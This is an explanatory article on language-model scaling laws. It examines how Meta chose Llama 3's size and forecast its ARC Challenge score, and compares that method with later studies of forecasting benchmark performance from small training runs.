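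Besiroglu and colleagues point out that overtraining is usually worthwhile because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model with about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal run could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of that, but the resulting model would have had about 34 billion parameters and needed four times as much compute to run. In FLOPs alone, the smaller model's savings make up for its extra training after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to runs with far fewer tokens per parameter than the 1,900 that Meta used.

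Other developers have moved the same way. The research group Epoch AI has compiled training data for models released up to July 2025, including these:

| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 29 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 19 |
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 72 billion | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 214 |
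| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 26 |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 248 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 438 |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters more than sevenfold for its 70B model. Alibaba raised it about sixfold in ten months for its 72B Qwen models. The very large dense models stayed much closer to the compute-optimal range.

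Many of the largest recent models use a mixture of experts, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters can be calculated using either all the parameters or only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 22 training tokens per parameter counting all 671 billion parameters, but 400 counting only the 37 billion it uses for each token. For Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, the figures are 16 and 484. Meta changed to this design in April 2025 with Llama 4. Its Maverick model has about 400 billion parameters, nearly the same as Llama 3 405B, but uses only 17 billion for each token.

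## How Meta forecast a benchmark score before training

Meta's second procedure forecast the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice school science questions. The forecast used the same small compute-optimal models as the size rule, but Meta did not use it to choose the size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists two difficulties, the gap between general loss and benchmark scores and the noise in small runs. Meta therefore worked in two steps, first extrapolating the models' loss on the benchmark's correct answers and then converting that loss into a percentage of questions answered correctly.

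### From compute to answer loss

Answer loss is the negative log-likelihood that a model assigns to a benchmark question's correct answer. Meta divided it by the number of characters in the answer, which puts long and short answers on the same scale.

Meta fitted a line relating answer loss to training compute, using its compute-optimal models, all trained with at most 10^22 FLOPs. Meta calls the relation linear, but its plot has a logarithmic compute axis and a linear loss axis, so the answer loss falls by a constant amount each time compute grows tenfold. A straight line against compute itself would soon reach an impossible negative loss. The loss axis covers only 1.40 to 1.20, so the drop is at most about 0.04 per tenfold increase. The compute axis starts near 10^20 FLOPs, and Meta seems to have left out its smallest budgets. If so, the line was fitted to about six points.

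Llama 3 405B's compute budget was 3.6 orders of magnitude larger than that of the largest small runs, a gap Meta rounds up to four. The fitted line between compute and loss cannot continue forever, because the loss has to level off before it reaches zero. If the loss had started to level off within this range, Meta would have forecast too low a loss and too high a score.

General loss would have been simpler to use, since Meta already had it for every run. But it averages over all kinds of text, and the choice of text affects how loss relates to benchmark scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

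The problem shrinks when all the models learn from the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that such models have the same abilities whenever they have the same general loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy plotted against general loss fell on a single curve for runs that differed in size and in how they stretched a limited supply of text. Meta could not rely on this, because its second step combined models trained on two different mixtures of text.

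### From answer loss to a score

The second step fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the answer losses and scores of many models. Meta does not print its formula. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, adopted the approach with a curve equivalent to

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L is the answer loss. The constant b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. A weak model guesses, so a small improvement in its answer loss barely changes its score. Scores then climb quickly and flatten again near the top.

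Small models give little information about the top of the curve, where Meta expected the flagship to score. Meta therefore added the Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, 80 times as many as the largest small run. Bhagia and colleagues used only small models and instead added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100 percent.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different tokenizers, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Dividing by characters instead removes part of this problem. Suppose a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model assign the same probability to a 40-character answer, with a negative log-likelihood of 48. At their average rates for English, the Llama 2 tokenizer splits the answer into about 12.6 tokens and the Llama 3 tokenizer into about 10.2. The loss per token is 3.8 for the Llama 2 model and 4.7 for the Llama 3 model, but the loss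 per character is 1.2 for both. Bhagia and colleagues divide by bytes for the same reason.

The difference in training text is harder to correct. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers, so two models with equal answer loss can have different scores. If Llama 2's training text affected those probabilities differently from Llama 3's, including the Llama 2 models would shift the top of the curve away from the scores Llama 3 models would get. Meta does not report a fit that excludes the Llama 2 models.

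One possible remedy is to include the wrong answers in the loss. Bhagia and colleagues tried this on two large models. On MMLU, the forecast error grew from about 1 percent of the actual score to 18 percent for one model and 20 percent for the other, but the change improved forecasts on some other benchmarks.

### The result on ARC Challenge

Meta reports that its forecast "only slightly underestimates" the 405B model's final score. It plots the comparison but gives no number for the forecast. The base model scored 96.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.1 points. The 96.9 percent in Meta's table of headline results is for the fine-tuned model. The model card on Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page also lists 96.1 percent for the 405B base model, with 25 example questions in the prompt. Meta's formula for the interval implies that the test had about 1,200 questions,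 so the model got fewer than 50 wrong.

A score as high as 96 percent is a lenient test of the method. On a simple logistic curve from 0 to 1, the slope is k × accuracy × (1 − accuracy), where k is a constant. The slope is 0.25k at 50 percent and 0.038k at 96 percent, so a small error in answer loss changes the forecast about 6.5 times as much at 50 percent as at 96 percent. An error large enough to lower a forecast from 50 percent to 40 percent would lower one of 96 percent to about 94 percent. If the curve starts at 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options, the ratio is still about 4.4.

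The axes of Meta's plot allow a rough estimate of how much errors in the loss would affect the forecast. Suppose the curve were a simple logistic, rising from 30 percent at a loss of 1.40 to 96 percent at 1.20. An error of 0.01 in the answer loss would then change the forecast by about 5 points near the middle of the curve, but by only 0.8 points at 96 percent. If the slope of the line in the first step were off by 10 percent, the predicted loss at the flagship model's compute budget would be off by about 0.013. That would change the forecast by about 6 points near the middle and 1 point at 96 percent.

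A crude guess would also have come close. The April 2024 version of Llama 3 70B scored 93.1 percent, so guessing the same score for the 405B model would have missed by 3 points. But Meta did not have the 70B score when it began training the 405B model in January, and its method needed only small training runs and older models.

Percentage points also make forecast errors near a perfect score look small. A forecast of 94 percent when the true score is 96 predicts 50 percent more wrong answers than the model gives. The direction of Meta's error is more informative than its size. The forecast was too low, so a levelling-off of the answer loss was probably not the main problem. The mathematics and newer web pages that Meta added during the large run may have raised the score above the trend, though Meta does not test this.

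ARC Challenge is the only benchmark for which Meta shows a forecast. The forecast was not far off on this easy test, but that is little evidence of how accurate the method would be on a harder one.

### Choosing the training text

Meta used a similar method to choose its mixture of training text. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform. It then picked a candidate, trained a larger model on it and tested that model on several benchmarks. The final mixture was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text.

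This is easier than forecasting a score because the predictions only have to put the mixtures in the right order. But it needs a measure that compares different training texts fairly, and the CoQA example shows that general loss may not. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by ranking 25 text collections for a model with 1 billion parameters. The study used models of 4 million to 90 million parameters and measured how well each predicted the words of expert-written solutions. This method ranked the collections as well as ordinary benchmark tests on small models did, and it used roughly 10,000 times less compute.

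Meta tested small specialized datasets with less compute than a full set of scaling experiments would take. It took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset, while lowering the learning rate to zero. By the 6ND formula, each test takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, or a fifth of a single run at Meta's largest experimental budget.

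### How the method does on other benchmarks

Earlier in 2024, Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average error over 17 tasks from the loss on C4. An average is easier to forecast than a single score because errors on individual tasks can cancel out. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues examined the 46 tasks in Gadre's data one at a time and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as general loss fell. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse, or jumped suddenly.

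That figure does not measure how often Meta's method fails. Lourie and colleagues related scores to general loss rather than answer loss, and they looked for a straight-line trend after a simple transformation. They counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Meta fitted an S-shaped curve and used larger models to locate its upper part. Lourie and colleagues also describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better techniques might improve.

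Their comparison of two experimental setups raises an objection that is harder to answer. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, changed predictably with scale in one setup and erratically in the other, even though both included models trained on C4. The setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A good forecast in one setting is therefore weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate in another.

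Bhagia and colleagues ran a closer test of Meta's method, using answer loss and a sigmoid. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on one to ten times the amount of text that is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla rule. From these they forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, which had used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. The small models were overtrained to different degrees, which compute alone does not capture, so the first step predicted answer loss from model size and token count separately.

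| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model (% of actual score) | Error for the 13B model (% of actual score) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Social IQa | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| ARC Easy | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 16.9 | 17.5 |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight was about 4 points, so the average error on the other four must have been between 6 and 8.

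The largest relative errors were on ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta chose to show, and the forecasts were again too low. For the 7B model, the first step overestimated the answer loss by 7 percent. The second step missed the score by 7.6 percent when given the true loss, and by 16.9 percent when given the predicted one. Meta's forecast may have been more accurate because its small models were larger, because it also used the Llama 2 models, or because the final score was near the ceiling.

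Using general loss, measured on C4, as the middle step instead of answer loss cut the prediction error on ARC Challenge for the 7B model from 16.9 to 1.4 percent, but raised the error on MMLU for the 13B model from 0.7 to 5 percent. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 may happen to contain text similar to some of the benchmarks, and they still recommend answer loss in general.

They also found that benchmarks whose answer loss fluctuated more near the end of a small model's training tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model. A developer can check for this before the large run. ARC Challenge was among the noisier benchmarks in their analysis, and HellaSwag was the steadiest.

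Average scores still look predictable in newer work. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses the same method on 17 tasks, predicting answer loss from compute and then accuracy from answer loss. It then converts the average accuracy into a score for a collection of 22 tasks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, the predicted score was 0.384 and the measured score was 0.387. That model used less compute than the largest of Meta's small runs, so the match is weak evidence that the method works for long extrapolations.

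### Skipping the middle step

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the answer loss is an unnecessary detour. At Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They predicted scores directly from compute with the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α,

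where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. (A and α are constants for each benchmark, unrelated to the earlier ones.) If tenfold compute halves the left-hand side, a model at 50 percent on this scale moves to 71, then 84, then 92 percent. The formula can therefore produce an S-shaped curve without a second step.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the scores of larger runs. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step method with a sigmoid was off by 4.7. Answer loss and accuracy were strongly related, so the researchers attribute the two-step method's larger error to a small error in the first step growing when the second step converts it into a score.

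Their largest test model used only 6.7 times as much compute as the runs behind the fit, compared with 3,800 times for Meta's flagship. A direct formula is unlikely to be far off over such a short extrapolation. The two-step fits also had no older, larger models to help determine the top of the curve. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried direct prediction, with a different formula, and their predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. The choice of formula evidently matters at least as much as the number of steps, and nobody has compared the two methods over an extrapolation as long as Meta's.

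### Benchmarks that small models fail

The direct formula needs small models that already do better than guessing, and Krajewski and colleagues used only runs at least 5 points above that level. Answer loss is useful for weaker models too, because it can improve before the score does. But the second step still needs some models with good scores. For ARC Challenge, Meta used Llama 2 models. If every existing model fails a new benchmark, there are no high scores from which to estimate the upper part of the curve.

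van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly a direct forecast can fail in this situation. They used a series of models trained with up to 10^23 FLOPs and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores stayed near zero until about 10^22 FLOPs, and the largest model reached 25.9 percent. A standard curve of accuracy against compute, fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error by only 1 point.

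Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by giving the small models help. The model is either given part of a worked solution or guided at each token by a stronger model with access to the solution. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, so even very small models provide usable data. The researchers fitted one curve to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to forecast the score without it. Using models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, they came within 3 points of the largest model's GSM8K score. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

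Patel and colleagues used measurements along a whole expert solution, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top few guesses, instead of the loss on a short final answer. When they extrapolated from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much compute, their forecasts had roughly half the error of those based on general loss or compute.

Both approaches use Meta's idea of measuring progress on the task before the score starts to change. They also require full solutions, not just correct answers, and a person or a stronger model has to write these first.
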